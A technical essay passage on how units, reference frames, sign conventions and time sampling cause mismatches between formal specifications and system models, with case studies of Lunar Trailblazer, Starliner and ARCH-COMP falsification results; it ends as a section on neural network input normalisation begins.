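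Dimensions are a poor guide in other cases. The conversion example in QUDT's user guide starts with a milligray and finds every unit with the same dimension vector. The results include the millisievert, with a factor of 1.0, which is wrong by a factor of 20 for alpha radiation. UCUM would make the same mistake because it defines grays and sieverts identically. The two systems also disagree with each other:

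| Conversion | UCUM | QUDT, by dimension vector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 radians per second to hertz | Refused, because the radian is a base unit | Allowed, giving 50 Hz, although the object turns only 8 times a second |
| 1 mole per second to hertz | Allowed, giving 6 × 10²³ Hz, because a mole is a plain number | Refused, because the mole is a base unit |
| Relative humidity to the interest rate on savings | Allowed, because both are percentages | Allowed, because both are dimensionless |

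A program could use QUDT for a stricter test, requiring units to match in quantity kind as well as dimension. According to QUDT's guide, 37 units have the dimension of force, including joules per metre and newtons per radian, but only the 23 mentioned above have the quantity kind "force".

QUDT's quantity kinds vary in how specific they are. For degrees Fahrenheit, QUDT lists temperature, boiling point, melting point and flash point. A safety specification might require a tank's temperature to stay below the flash point of the fuel inside. A program that required identical kinds would reject this sensible comparison. To accept it, the program would have to treat flash point as a type of temperature.

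The vocabularies differ more on relative humidity. QUDT gives it its own unit, `unit:PERCENT_RH`, and links it to the quantity kind "pressure ratio". UCUM lets an author write `%{RH}`, but programs ignore the note in braces and read a plain percentage. *Report from the CIPM Forum on Metrology and Digitalization (FORUM-MD)* (Rourke, 2026) describes a request from thermometry experts for a "%rh" unit in BIPM's digital framework. Richard Brown, president of the committee on units, objected that allowing such labels could lead to many more from chemistry. BIPM's staff suggested recording humidity as a quantity instead.

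BIPM's approach is tidier because it separates the quantity being measured, humidity, from the percentage used to express it. But under that approach, a file with a field for the unit and none for the quantity would not record that the number is a humidity.

### Arbitrary and logarithmic units

Some medical units have no fixed relation to the SI because they depend on a laboratory procedure. UCUM calls them arbitrary units. Until version 1.6 it treated them all as dimensionless, so a program could convert Bodansky units, which measure an enzyme, into Todd units, which measure an antibody. Since version 1.7 it has forbidden conversion between an arbitrary unit and any other unit.

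Even with a shared vocabulary, one arbitrary unit can mean several things. An international unit is 0.3 micrograms of retinol for vitamin A but 0.025 micrograms for vitamin D. UCUM uses the same code, `[iU]`, for both. The code doesn't identify the substance, so a check of the codes can't reject a comparison between the two.

Logarithmic units such as the decibel express a ratio to a reference value, which people often leave out. The usual reference is 20 micropascals for sound in air and 1 micropascal for sound under water, so a level of 120 dB means a pressure of 20 pascals in air but 1 pascal under water. UCUM has codes that include a reference, such as `B[SPL]` for sound pressure in air, but a plain `dB` is also valid. A specification that limits a ship's sonar noise therefore needs to state the reference as well as the number.

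### Errors in the published data

When many programs take their conversion factors from one vocabulary, an error in it affects them all. A release note in an earlier edition of UCUM's *The Unified Code for Units of Measure* describes such an error. After the maintainers changed the format of their master file in 2002, a conversion error removed the minus sign and the first digit from exponents. The mass of a proton, 1.67 × 10⁻²⁴ grams, would have become 1.67 × 10⁴ grams, or nearly 17 kilograms.

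Smaller errors than that one are easier to miss. QUDT's user guide states that an inch is 0.0245 metres, when it is 0.0254. The worked example beside it gives the right answer, so this is only a misprint, but a programmer who copied the number by hand would get lengths 3.5 per cent too short. UnitsML's *UnitsDB*, another database of units, carries a warning that its conversion factors predate the latest revision of the SI.

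It is unclear how common such errors are. In 2019, Keil and Schindler checked eight unit ontologies and the relevant parts of Wikidata, both automatically and by hand, and found mistakes.

Converting a value to another unit and back is a poor test of a conversion factor, because an error in the factor cancels out. Comparing the factors in two vocabularies is better, provided they weren't copied from the same source. QUDT, for example, took much of its conversion data from NIST, so it can't serve as an independent check on another vocabulary that did the same.

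### Naming the thing itself

Even a vocabulary with perfect units and kinds would not separate altitude above sea level from altitude above the ground. Climate scientists deal with this problem through the Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions, a set of rules for labelling data files. A variable in a CF file can have a "standard name" from a public list of several thousand, each with a written definition and a usual unit. Two of them are:

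- `altitude`: height above the geoid, which is roughly sea level, in metres
- `height`: vertical distance above the surface, in metres

If a specification required a `height` of at least 100 metres and the model supplied an `altitude`, a program could detect the different names and stop. The model could still give the value in feet, because CF lets authors choose any unit that converts to the usual one.

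CF names don't record whether an air temperature is a daily mean or a daily maximum, or whether a value is a temperature or a temperature difference. Those distinctions go in separate fields, and the conventions added the second one only recently. CF also relies on people to choose the correct name, because a program can't tell whether a variable called `height` really contains heights.

A CF standard name is much like one of Jackson's designations, a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what it stands for, except that a whole scientific field has agreed on it. Agreeing on such terms for every robot, power grid and hospital would take years. But the people writing one specification and one world model could write definitions for their few dozen shared variables in an afternoon or two.

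Blair Hall, of New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, and the metrologist Mark Kuster have proposed a more general solution, in which digital data would identify the kind of quantity and the scale as well as the number and unit. The type of scale determines which calculations make sense. For example, 20 metres is twice as long as 10 metres, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The difference between two Celsius temperatures is still meaningful, whereas differences on a hardness scale that only ranks minerals mean little.

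Under this approach, a program looks up a conversion by the kind of quantity as well as the two scales. It could convert an absorbed dose from grays to rads, an older unit for the same quantity, but could not convert it to sieverts unless an expert had supplied that conversion. This would correct the mistake in QUDT's example. It would also take more work, since somebody has to record the kind of each quantity and decide which conversions are valid.

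### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The SI Reference Point became available as a test version in March 2024. In June 2025, Meynadier reported that feature requests were accumulating and development resources were limited. The first stable release came a year later, and BIPM's *Première version stable du Point de référence du SI* (2026) describes uses such as digital calibration certificates and sensor networks. Rourke quotes a draft resolution for the 2026 General Conference on Weights and Measures that proposes extending the Reference Point so that machines can convert between the SI and other systems of units, and between different digital codes for the same unit.

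Adoption may be harder than the technical work. Rourke reports that business customers have shown little interest in digital calibration certificates because of the cost and time involved. NASA recently adopted a digital framework for units from the World Meteorological Organization instead of BIPM's.

Several vocabularies will therefore probably remain in use, and programs will have to translate between them. QUDT helps by listing other systems' codes for its units, and *The Semantic SI Ontology* describes a new ontology aligned with both QUDT and the SI Reference Point. Translating a newton is simple because it means the same everywhere. But `unit:PERCENT_RH` also records that the percentage is a relative humidity, and a translator will lose that information if the receiving format has no separate field for the quantity.

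## How do reference frames and sign conventions come to disagree?

A position or velocity in space takes three numbers, which mean nothing without a reference frame made up of an origin and three axes. The origin works like the zero of a temperature scale. The axes are another source of mismatch, because engineers who agree on the origin and unit can still disagree about which number comes first or which direction is positive.

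### One point in four frames

Suppose a drone detects a branch 10 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 1 metre below. If every frame has its origin at the drone, the branch's coordinates depend only on the axes:

| Directions of x, y and z | Where engineers use them | Coordinates in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, left, up | Robot bodies in ROS | (10, −2, −1) |
| Forward, right, down | The PX4 drone autopilot | (10, 2, 1) |
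| Right, down, forward | Camera images in ROS | (2, 1, 10) |
| Right, up, backward | Cameras in Isaac Sim, a robot simulator | (2, −1, −10) |

Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* gives the ROS conventions, Duckietown's *Reference frames* gives PX4's, and NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Conventions* gives the simulator's. All four rows are correct and in metres, so a unit check accepts any mixture of them. If a program treated the ROS camera's coordinates as body coordinates, it would place the branch 2 metres ahead, 1 metre to the left and 10 metres up.

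Frames fixed to the ground differ too. ROS uses east-north-up axes, while PX4 uses north-east-down. A drone that flies east at 3 m/s and north at 4 m/s while climbing at 1 m/s has the velocity (3, 4, 1) in ROS and (4, 3, −1) in PX4. Its total speed is 5.1 m/s in both, so the mismatch would not affect a speed limit.

Suppose a specification requires z ≤ 120 to keep a drone within 120 metres of the ground, but the model uses north-east-down axes, in which z is negative above the ground. At a height of 500 metres, z is −500 and the specification holds. It holds at every height, so a verifier could prove it for a drone that climbs without limit.

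These mismatches tend to arise where components from different sources meet. Open Robotics publishes conventions to prevent them, but ROS 2 does not enforce those conventions at runtime. Open Robotics also notes that motion sensors report in frames that their manufacturers choose. *Coordinate System Conventions*, in the manual for the drone driver bebop_autonomy, lists four sets of conventions for a single drone. Measured vertical velocity is positive downwards, but the command for vertical motion is positive upwards.

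Suppose a program is meant to make this drone climb at 1 m/s. When the drone climbs at that speed, its measured velocity is −1 m/s, so the program calculates a shortfall of 2 m/s and commands a faster climb. The apparent shortfall grows as the drone climbs faster.

### Which way is a positive rotation?

Engineers usually define the sign of a rotation with the right-hand rule. If the right thumb points along the axis, the fingers curl in the positive direction, so reversing the axis reverses the sign of every angle.

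In ROS, the vertical axis points up, so a robot's heading, or yaw, increases anticlockwise. It is zero when the robot faces east. A compass bearing is zero at north and increases clockwise, which gives

yaw = 90° − bearing

A robot facing north has a bearing of 0° and a yaw of 90°. The two angles are equal when it faces north-east (45°) or south-west (225°), so a test in either of those directions would not reveal a mismatch.

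A full orientation in three dimensions needs more than a heading. Open Robotics discourages the familiar method, three successive turns known as Euler angles, because it has 24 valid conventions. It prefers quaternions, which represent a rotation by an angle θ about an axis (a, b, c) of length 1 as four numbers:

w = cos(θ/2), x = a sin(θ/2), y = b sin(θ/2), z = c sin(θ/2)

Some software stores the w component of a quaternion first and some stores it last. With w first, a quarter-turn to the left is (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71). Software that expects w last reads this as a quarter-turn about the forward axis, which would put a robot on its side. "No rotation", or (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes a half-turn that puts the robot upside down. The squares of the components still sum to 1, so the usual check for a valid quaternion passes.

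NVIDIA's robot-learning software has changed the order of its quaternion components twice. Isaac Gym put w last, and the learning extensions for Isaac Sim put it first, according to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*. *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0* explains that the newer Isaac Lab has moved w back to the end to match NVIDIA's physics engines. A neural network trained to control a robot with one order still needs that order after a move to another simulator. Its weights don't record the convention, so whoever moves it has to know to reorder its inputs.

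NVIDIA supplies a tool that searches a user's code for lists of four numbers whose squares add up to 1 and flags likely quaternions in the old order. NVIDIA advises users to review the results, since some lists may be colours or bounding boxes. The order can't always be determined from the numbers alone. For example, (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) is a plausible rotation in either order.

Software combines rotations by multiplying quaternions, and there are also two conventions for that multiplication. Sommer, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2018), in *Why and How to Avoid the Flipped Quaternion Multiplication*, explain that much of the literature on spacecraft has switched from William Rowan Hamilton's original product to one that swaps the two factors. The order of rotations affects the result. For example, a quarter-turn about the forward axis leaves a forward-pointing arrow unchanged, and a quarter-turn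 about the vertical then points it left. If the vertical turn comes first, the arrow ends up pointing upwards.

Sommer and colleagues found Hamilton's rule in nearly all major software packages, but they found both rules in robotics and aerospace, and even within NASA. A quaternion can also describe either how an object turns or how the world's coordinates change for an observer turning with it. Confusing the two can reverse every rotation. Sommer and colleagues cite one classification with 12 combinations of such choices.

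### The loss of Lunar Trailblazer

A reversed axis contributed to the loss of Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA satellite meant to map water on the Moon. Lockheed Martin Space built it and JPL managed the project. It launched on 26 February 2025, and operators lost contact the next day. JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* (2025) reported that the satellite's solar arrays had not faced the Sun properly and its batteries had run down.

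NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), dated 26 August, traces the pointing error to a definition. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) made the report public after a freedom of information request.

Each array turned on a gimbal, a motorised pivot. The interface control document required a positive angle to turn each gimbal clockwise. Under the right-hand rule, a positive turn looks clockwise from outside the spacecraft if the axis points into it. But the engineers who prepared the array commands had defined the axes as pointing outwards, so their positive angles meant anticlockwise turns.

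An array that should have turned by θ therefore turned by −θ and ended up 2θ from its target. This hardly matters when θ is small. At θ = 10 degrees, the array is 20 degrees off and still catches 94 per cent of the light. At θ = 45 degrees it is edge-on to the Sun, and at θ = 90 degrees it faces directly away, which fits NPR's account that the arrays pointed 180 degrees from the Sun.

Lockheed Martin had tested the gimbals and found that positive commands turned each one clockwise, as the document required. The hardware and the document were both right, but the test did not involve the faulty axis definition.

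During this test, someone flagged that the two arrays turned in opposite directions. The team closed the issue with a note that the software's commands would account for the difference and point both arrays the same way. This resolved the mismatch between the arrays but left open whether they would face the Sun.

Comparing the software's axis definitions with the hard-coded launch targets or with Janus, an earlier spacecraft in the same Lockheed Martin product line, would have made the definitions look correct. Engineers had calculated the targets from the same wrong axes, and Janus had the same error.

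An end-to-end phasing test should have caught the error. In this test, the final flight software moves the real arrays so engineers can see whether they turn the right way. The project's list of mandatory tests included a phasing test, but Lockheed Martin's testing did not use the final software and flight commands, and the project overlooked this exception. Shortly before shipping the spacecraft, when the gimbals could no longer move, the team loaded a new configuration for safe mode, the state a spacecraft enters after a fault.

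Other faults contributed to the loss, and NASA concluded that the team could have recovered from any one of them given enough time. Operators corrected the arrays' pointing in flight but did not save the correction in permanent memory. A wrong threshold for detecting excess voltage caused repeated resets, and each reset restored the wrong pointing. (A power specialist had corrected the threshold before launch, but the new value never reached the software.) The radio then restarted in the wrong configuration, and for four hours operators could detect its signal but could not send the commands they had prepared to turn the arrays. When the radio started correctly, it lost power within five minutes.

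As with Mars Climate Orbiter, the interface document was correct and part of the software did not follow it.

### Giving a transform a type

Programmers can make the frame part of a value's type, as they can with a unit. A transform converts coordinates from one frame to another, usually by a rotation R and a shift of origin t:

p_B = R × p_A + t

The type of this transform is "from A to B", and a compiler can apply a few rules to it:

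- A transform from A to B accepts only points in frame A and returns points in frame B.
- A transform from A to B followed by one from B to C gives a transform from A to C. If the middle frames differ, the compiler reports an error.
- The inverse of a transform from A to B is a transform from B to A.
- A program can add or compare vectors only if they are in the same frame.

*Sguaba*, which describes a library of the same name for the Rust programming language from the defence company Helsing, gives the example of a pilot who sees an object 400 metres away, 20 degrees to the right of the plane's nose and 10 degrees above it. In the plane's own axes, the object is 370 metres forward, 135 metres to the right and 69 metres up. Because the plane is heading 8 degrees east of north with its nose tilted up by 45 degrees, the same object is 192 metres north of the plane, 163 metres east of it and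 311 metres above it.

A program that mistook the first set of numbers for the second would place the object about 240 metres too low. Sguaba gives the two sets different types, so the compiler rejects the mistake and the programmer has to supply a transform. Helsing reports that the library has been very useful for eliminating such errors in its own code, but gives no counts.

The phrase "from A to B" is ambiguous without a convention. ROS developers speak of a transform from a parent frame, such as a map, to a child frame, such as a robot's body. But Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) point out in *PhysFrame* that software uses this transform to convert coordinates from the child to the parent. A programmer who takes the name literally will apply the inverse of the transform they need.

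### Inferring frames in existing code

Most robot code has no frame types. *SA4U*'s checker infers frames for drone firmware, and PhysFrame infers them for ROS projects. PhysFrame takes frame names from the code and from launch files, which describe where fixed parts such as cameras sit on the robot. It takes the axes from ROS conventions, which require forward-left-up for a robot's body and right-down-forward for a camera image. It then uses typing rules to track this information through the program.

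A rotation between two axis conventions only swaps or reverses axes, so every entry in its matrix is 0, 1 or −1. For these rotations, PhysFrame records which old axis each new axis follows, and it can combine several such records into one. It treats any other rotation as unknown.

The main example in *PhysFrame* is code that connects ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds a map from camera images. ORB-SLAM2 uses right-down-forward axes, while ROS uses forward-left-up for both the camera's body and the map. The conversion should change the ROS axes to ORB-SLAM2's, apply the camera's position and orientation, and change the axes back, but the programmer left out the last step.

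If the camera is at the map's origin and faces along the map's forward axis, the coordinates of the branch from the earlier example change from (10, −2, −1) to (2, 1, 10), so ROS places the branch 10 metres above the camera. PhysFrame combined the constant matrices in the code, found that they changed forward-left-up into right-down-forward, and reported an error because both frames should have been forward-left-up.

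Kate and colleagues ran PhysFrame on 180 projects, and it flagged 190 inconsistencies. After examining the code, they judged 154 (81 per cent) to be real. They reported 52 to developers, who replied to 18 and fixed or acknowledged the problem in 15 of those.

Few of the 154 involved wrong geometry. In 92 cases, the programmer had published a value without naming its frame, and in 29 the programmer had reversed the parent and child in a transform's name. Of 17 reports of incorrect transforms, like the one in the ORB-SLAM2 code, only eight were real. A missing name can still cause errors. One package published GPS positions without a frame, so another package used the robot's origin as the receiver's position, which is wrong if the receiver is mounted elsewhere.

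Some false alarms are unavoidable unless programmers declare their frames. A quarter-turn in the code may be a change of axes, or it may mean that someone mounted the camera sideways. The numbers are the same in both cases, and PhysFrame assumes a change of axes. Kate and colleagues expect that a reliable checker would need these declarations.

In *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), each robot module declares its reference frames, the hardware it needs and other assumptions in an interface contract, and a checker compares the contracts before the robot runs. This predicted 10 of 32 documented bugs in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while checks of message types and communication settings predicted at most 19 per cent. The clearest gains came from hardware conflicts and changes between software versions, so the figures are only weak evidence that the contracts catch frame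 mismatches. The frame check also compares only names, so it would accept two modules that both declare "camera" but use different axes.

### The right type with the wrong numbers

A frame type records which frames a transform connects, but not whether the transform's numbers are correct. Lunar Trailblazer's error could have passed a frame check, because a rotation from the spacecraft's frame to an array's frame has the same type whether its axis points in or out. Every longer transform built from that rotation also has the same type either way.

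Rust programmers use the keyword `unsafe` to mark code whose safety the compiler cannot check, usually because it handles memory directly. Helsing's *Crate sguaba* explains that programmers must also use it to construct most of Sguaba's transforms, since wrong parameters would undermine the types. In the pilot example, they must mark the claim that the GPS position is the origin of the plane's north-east-down frame. The claim may still be false, but a reviewer can search for the keyword and check each such claim.

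Another gap is that Sguaba gives a moving frame the same type at every moment, even though the origin of a plane's frame moves 200 metres in a second when the plane flies at 200 m/s. Helsing sees no obvious remedy, because a separate type for every moment would require infinitely many types.

Checking the determinant can catch some sign errors. A rotation matrix has a determinant of 1, and accidentally reversing one axis changes this to −1. But a rotation by −θ instead of θ also has a determinant of 1, so this check would have missed Trailblazer's error. Converting a point to another frame and back is no better a test than converting a quantity to another unit and back.

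The numbers have to be compared with something physical, as in a phasing test. The people who write the specification and the world model can do a small version of this on paper by each writing down the coordinates of the same point, such as a branch 10 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 1 metre below. There are 48 ways to assign x, y and z to the forward, sideways and vertical directions (six orders and eight combinations of signs), and each gives this point different coordinates. A branch straight ahead would be a poor choice, because eight of the 48 give it the coordinates (10, 0, 0). If the origins might differ as well, they need to compare more than one point. For angles, they could each write down the yaw of a robot facing north.

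## When do a specification and a model mean different things by time?

Like a position, a time needs a unit and an origin. Many models represent time only as a sequence of steps, so someone has to translate a requirement about the next 20 seconds into one about a number of steps. A proof about the steps may not cover the moments between them.

### Two readings of one formula

Engineers often write timed requirements in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Metric temporal logic (MTL) and signal temporal logic (STL) give these words time bounds. For example,

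always[0, 20] v < 120

requires the speed v to stay below 120 for the next 20 time units, and

eventually[0, 5] brake

requires the brake to come on at some moment in the next 5. Neither formula records whether a time unit is a second.

In the continuous reading, a signal has a value at every moment, and "always" covers all of them. In the discrete reading, a signal is a list of samples, and a formula's time bounds count positions in the list. Furia and Rossi (2018), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, give a good reason for using the discrete reading. Over continuous time, no algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether at least one signal satisfies it. Over discrete time, such an algorithm exists, though it can be very slow.

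Suppose a warehouse robot drives along a corridor at 2 m/s, and a specification forbids it to enter the strip between 2.8 and 3.3 metres from its starting point. A model with one-second steps puts the robot at 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres. The specification holds at every step, but the robot spends a quarter of a second in the strip between two steps.

Whether the moments between samples can change the verdict depends on the formula:

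| Formula | If it holds at the samples | If it fails at the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | p may still fail between samples | p really does fail |
| Eventually p | p really does occur | p may still occur between samples |

A proof of an "always" formula can therefore be wrong, and so can a counterexample to an "eventually" formula.

### From samples to continuous time

Furia and Rossi describe three differences between the readings, using a sampling period of 0.3 time units:

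- The bounds need rescaling. A bound of 2 becomes 2 ÷ 0.3 = 20/3 steps, which is not a whole number.
- The discrete formula covers only the sampling instants.
- Sampling can miss fast changes. If a condition holds once, for a quarter of a sampling period, a sampler that starts at a random moment has only a one in four chance of catching it.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a result carries over. The formula must be "flat", meaning that no temporal operator appears inside another. The conditions mentioned in the formula must change no more than once per sampling period. The bounds must also allow for one sampling period of uncertainty at each end.

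Even when a system changes slowly, a specification can hold at every sample and fail between samples. Suppose a beacon is on for one second and off for four, and the specification requires that, at every moment, it is on at some point in the next 3 seconds. A model samples the beacon once a second, at the start and end of each flash and three times between flashes. At every sample, the beacon is on either then or at one of the next three samples, so the specification holds in the model. But half a second after a flash ends, the beacon will stay off for another 3.5 seconds, so the specification fails.

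The direction of the adjustment depends on whether the aim is to prove a requirement or to refute it. With a period of 0.3 seconds and a bound of 2 seconds, Furia and Rossi's rules give these ranges, where step 0 is the current sample:

| Requirement in continuous time | Steps to check for a proof | Steps to check for a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| p at some moment in the next 2 seconds | 1 to 5 | 0 to 7 |
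| p throughout the next 2 seconds | −1 to 8 | 0 to 6 |

Rounding 20/3 to 7 and checking steps 0 to 7 would prove neither requirement. For "eventually", the check would allow p to occur almost 2.4 seconds later. For "always", it would guarantee p only from 0.3 to 1.8 seconds.

Furia and Rossi's verification method is incomplete because its checks on the samples can neither prove nor refute some formulas. Furia and Rossi prove that no smaller adjustment of the bounds would work in general.

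The restriction to flat formulas still allows most common timing requirements, such as "every request gets a response within 5 seconds", because a flat formula can be required to hold at every moment. The requirement for slow changes is harder to meet. When a noisy speed signal hovers around 30, the condition v ≤ 30 can switch between true and false many times a second. The samples can't show that this never happens, so the evidence has to come from knowledge of the physical system.

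### Safety margins

A margin on the signal's value avoids this difficulty for simple limits. Suppose v changes by at most L per second and the samples are δ seconds apart. No moment between two samples is more than δ/2 from the nearer one, so v can exceed that sample by at most Lδ/2. If every sample satisfies

v ≤ c − Lδ/2

then v ≤ c holds at every moment in between as well.

For a car that can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², samples one second apart need a margin of 1.5 m/s, and samples a tenth of a second apart need 0.15 m/s. For the warehouse robot, the margin is 2 × 1/2 = 1 metre. Widening the forbidden strip by a metre at each end makes it run from 1.8 to 4.3 metres. The samples at 2 and 4 metres then fall inside it, so the check correctly fails.

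Many STL tools already calculate the robustness of a signal, which measures how far the signal is from violating the formula. For "always v < 120", it is the smallest value of 120 − v. If the robustness at the samples is greater than Lδ/2, where L is a bound on how fast v can change and δ is the time between samples, the limit also holds between them. L has to be derived from something other than the samples, such as the car's maximum engine power.

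### Evidence from a competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that test and verify models combining continuous physics with discrete software. In its falsification category, tools look for inputs that make a simulated system violate a requirement. In 2021 the organisers began rerunning the submitted inputs to check whether the violations were real.

*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) lists the results by tool. The entries in its table add up to some 3,600 reported violations, of which about 380, or roughly one in ten, failed the check. The organisers had already fixed many problems by then, and they accepted near misses within a small tolerance.

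A tool called FalCAuN produced 160 of the failures. It reported 172 violations of three similar requirements on a car's automatic gearbox, and the organisers could confirm only 12. FalCAuN samples a system's inputs and outputs, learns a simplified model from them and searches that model for violations. Its samples were between 1 and 10 time units apart, and its developers warned that the counterexamples might not hold in continuous time.

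One of these requirements is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 time units, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4. A counterexample has to keep the engine below 3,000 for all 30 time units, but FalCAuN checked this only at its samples. If the engine briefly exceeded 3,000 between two samples, that would explain the failures. Ernst and colleagues report that the inputs missed a real violation by a small margin, with an average robustness of about 18. If that figure is in revolutions per minute, the engine was only 0.6 per cent over the limit on average.

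The 18 is hard to interpret because this formula's robustness is the larger of two differences, one in engine speed and one in road speed. A dimension checker would reject the comparison. ForeSee, another tool in the competition, avoids such comparisons because a signal with large values can mask one with small values.

Other failures had more ordinary causes, including a copying error and a wrongly transcribed formula. Two problems that the organisers found along the way also involved time:

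- The program that checked the results had inherited the wrong time bounds for one requirement, so it rejected correct results from other tools.
- Some teams submitted closely spaced input values, while others submitted only the points at which an input could change. The checking program had to fill in the gaps in the same way as each tool. If the throttle is 0 at time 0 and 100 at time 10, its value at time 5 is 0 if the program holds the last value and 50 if it draws a straight line.

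These were experts working on shared models and published formulas, so similar mistakes are probably at least as common elsewhere. But the failures due to sampling came mainly from one tool, whose developers had predicted them, so the one-in-ten figure is not an estimate of how often sampling causes errors.

By 2026, FalCAuN could track the highest and lowest values between its samples. According to Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, this prevents the problem unless one temporal operator appears inside another. Some of FalCAuN's results still failed validation, and Khandait and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the discrete reading. Their example of an unconfirmed result involves a requirement for a line of five cars. For every moment in the first 65 seconds, there must be a point within the next 30 seconds from which the gap between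 the last two cars stays at least 8 for 5 seconds. This formula nests temporal operators three levels deep, so Furia and Rossi's theorem does not cover it directly either.

### "Next" in continuous time

Another gearbox requirement is that after a shift into first gear, the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds. In a list of samples, a shift occurs when the car is not in first gear at one sample but is at the next. Continuous time has no next moment, since there is always another moment between any two. The competition therefore defines "next p" as "p at some moment between 0.001 and 0.1 time units from now".

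This definition depends on the sampling period. The 2026 rules list a sample step of 0.01 seconds for the gearbox model, which puts ten samples in the window. FalCAuN's samples for the same model are 2 seconds apart, so the window would contain none. "Next" would then be false everywhere, so no gear shift would register and the requirement would hold trivially. Khandait and colleagues state that FalCAuN cannot handle formulas with such short time bounds.

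A specification can also refer to times after the simulation ends. The simulation for the five-car requirement lasts 100 seconds. The 2021 report gave the requirement's time bounds as 65, 30 and 20 seconds, so the formula referred to events up to 115 seconds after the start. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the last bound as 5, which brings the total to 100.

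The 2026 rules still include a fuel control requirement that needs values up to 50 + 5 = 55 seconds, but the minimum simulation time is 51 seconds. A tool that simulates only the minimum must either ignore the missing four seconds or treat them as a failure, so two tools could reach different verdicts on the same signal. Adding up the bounds before running anything is an easy way to catch this mismatch.

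### Steps read as seconds

In PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, the 3 in the property `F<=3 stop` ("stop within 3") is a number of steps if the model is discrete-time and an amount of time if it is continuous-time. The unit of time is whatever the modeller used for the rates.

Suppose a pump must stop within 3 seconds of an alarm and then stay off for 20 seconds. The specification's author writes 3 and 20, but the verifier counts these in model steps, each a tenth of a second long. It therefore checks that the pump stops within 0.3 seconds and stays off for 2 seconds. The deadline is stricter than intended, but the required time off is only a tenth as long, so a pump that restarts after 5 seconds can pass. If each step were a minute, the deadline would be too loose instead, and a pump that took 2 minutes to stop could pass.

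A step count is a plain number, whereas a duration has the dimension of time, so a dimension checker could catch this mistake if the bounds had types. The author would write "20 s", and the tool would divide by the step length to get 200 steps.

Some tools come close to this. RTAMT, a library for monitoring STL formulas that one of the 2026 entrants used, lets the user set a time unit and a sampling period, and it rejects a bound that is not a whole number of periods. If the user sets neither, it assumes seconds and a period of one second, so a forgotten setting can still cause a mismatch. FalCAuN requires users to choose the time between samples because it needs that value to translate a formula into steps. In zlscheck, a 2021 entrant, the basic setting for how long each input value lasts is a number of simulation steps, though its developers could also express it in seconds because the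 step length was fixed.

PRISM and UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, have no units for time. Their users have to record the unit in a comment or a separate document. ARCH-COMP took the second course. Its 2021 rules often referred to "time units", while the 2026 rules list the simulation time and sample step of most models in seconds. (Connecting simulations that use different time steps causes further problems.)

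### The Starliner timer

Two clocks can measure seconds identically but start counting at different moments. On 20 December 2019, Boeing launched its uncrewed Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station on an Atlas V rocket. About half an hour after liftoff, once it had separated from the rocket, the capsule was supposed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit, but it did not.

Starliner carried out its flight plan automatically. Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues explain in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (2020) that each action had a trigger, such as the capsule's altitude, its distance from the station or the time since a previous action. The trigger that failed was mission elapsed time, which should count from liftoff.

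The capsule set this timer from the rocket's clock. NASA found that a coding error made the capsule read the clock before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time for liftoff. The capsule read it nearly 11 hours before launch, according to a NASA statement in Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* reports that the timer ran 11 hours ahead as a result. When the engine burn was due, the timer showed that the time for it had passed many hours earlier, so the software skipped the burn.

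Controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn after trouble with the radio link delayed them. The capsule reached a stable orbit but had used too much propellant to dock with the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days later.

A unit check would have found nothing wrong, since the timer counted at the right rate. Only its zero was wrong, so a trigger based on the time since separation would have worked. Even a separate type for "time since liftoff" would probably have missed the error, because the capsule was supposed to get that quantity from the rocket, which had not yet set it correctly. An interface contract could have covered this by stating that the value is valid only once the terminal count has begun. A simpler safeguard would have been to check that the timer read zero at liftoff.

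Testing missed the error because the joint simulation with the rocket's manufacturer ended too early. Aerospace America reports that Boeing sent flight computers to the manufacturer in Denver to simulate the launch, but the simulation stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. Boeing tested the rest of the mission in separate pieces. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, programme manager John Mulholland said that running the joint test "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the error. He added that the team had not recognised how much depended on the timer.

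Boeing promised to simulate the whole flight, from launch to docking, before every future mission. NASA also decided to review the interface control documents to make sure it knew the definitive source of the data passing between subsystems.

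## What does a neural network verifier check when inputs are normalised?

Engineers rarely give a neural network raw measurements in feet or seconds. Networks learn best when their inputs have similar, small ranges, so engineers normalise each input by subtracting a typical value μ and dividing by a typical spread σ:

x_scaled = (x − μ) / σ

Normalising a distance as (x − μ)/σ gives a number without units, because x, μ and σ are all in feet. A distance of 55,948 feet might become 0.6, and a speed of 1,145 feet per second might become 0.45. A dimension checker would let a program add the two normalised values.

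A network verifier tries to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given range, such as an output that stays below a limit. It reads the network from a file, which often leaves out the input scaling because other software does it before the network runs. In that case the verifier works only with scaled numbers that have no units, so someone has to convert a requirement stated in feet, for example, into limits on those numbers.

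### The embedding gap

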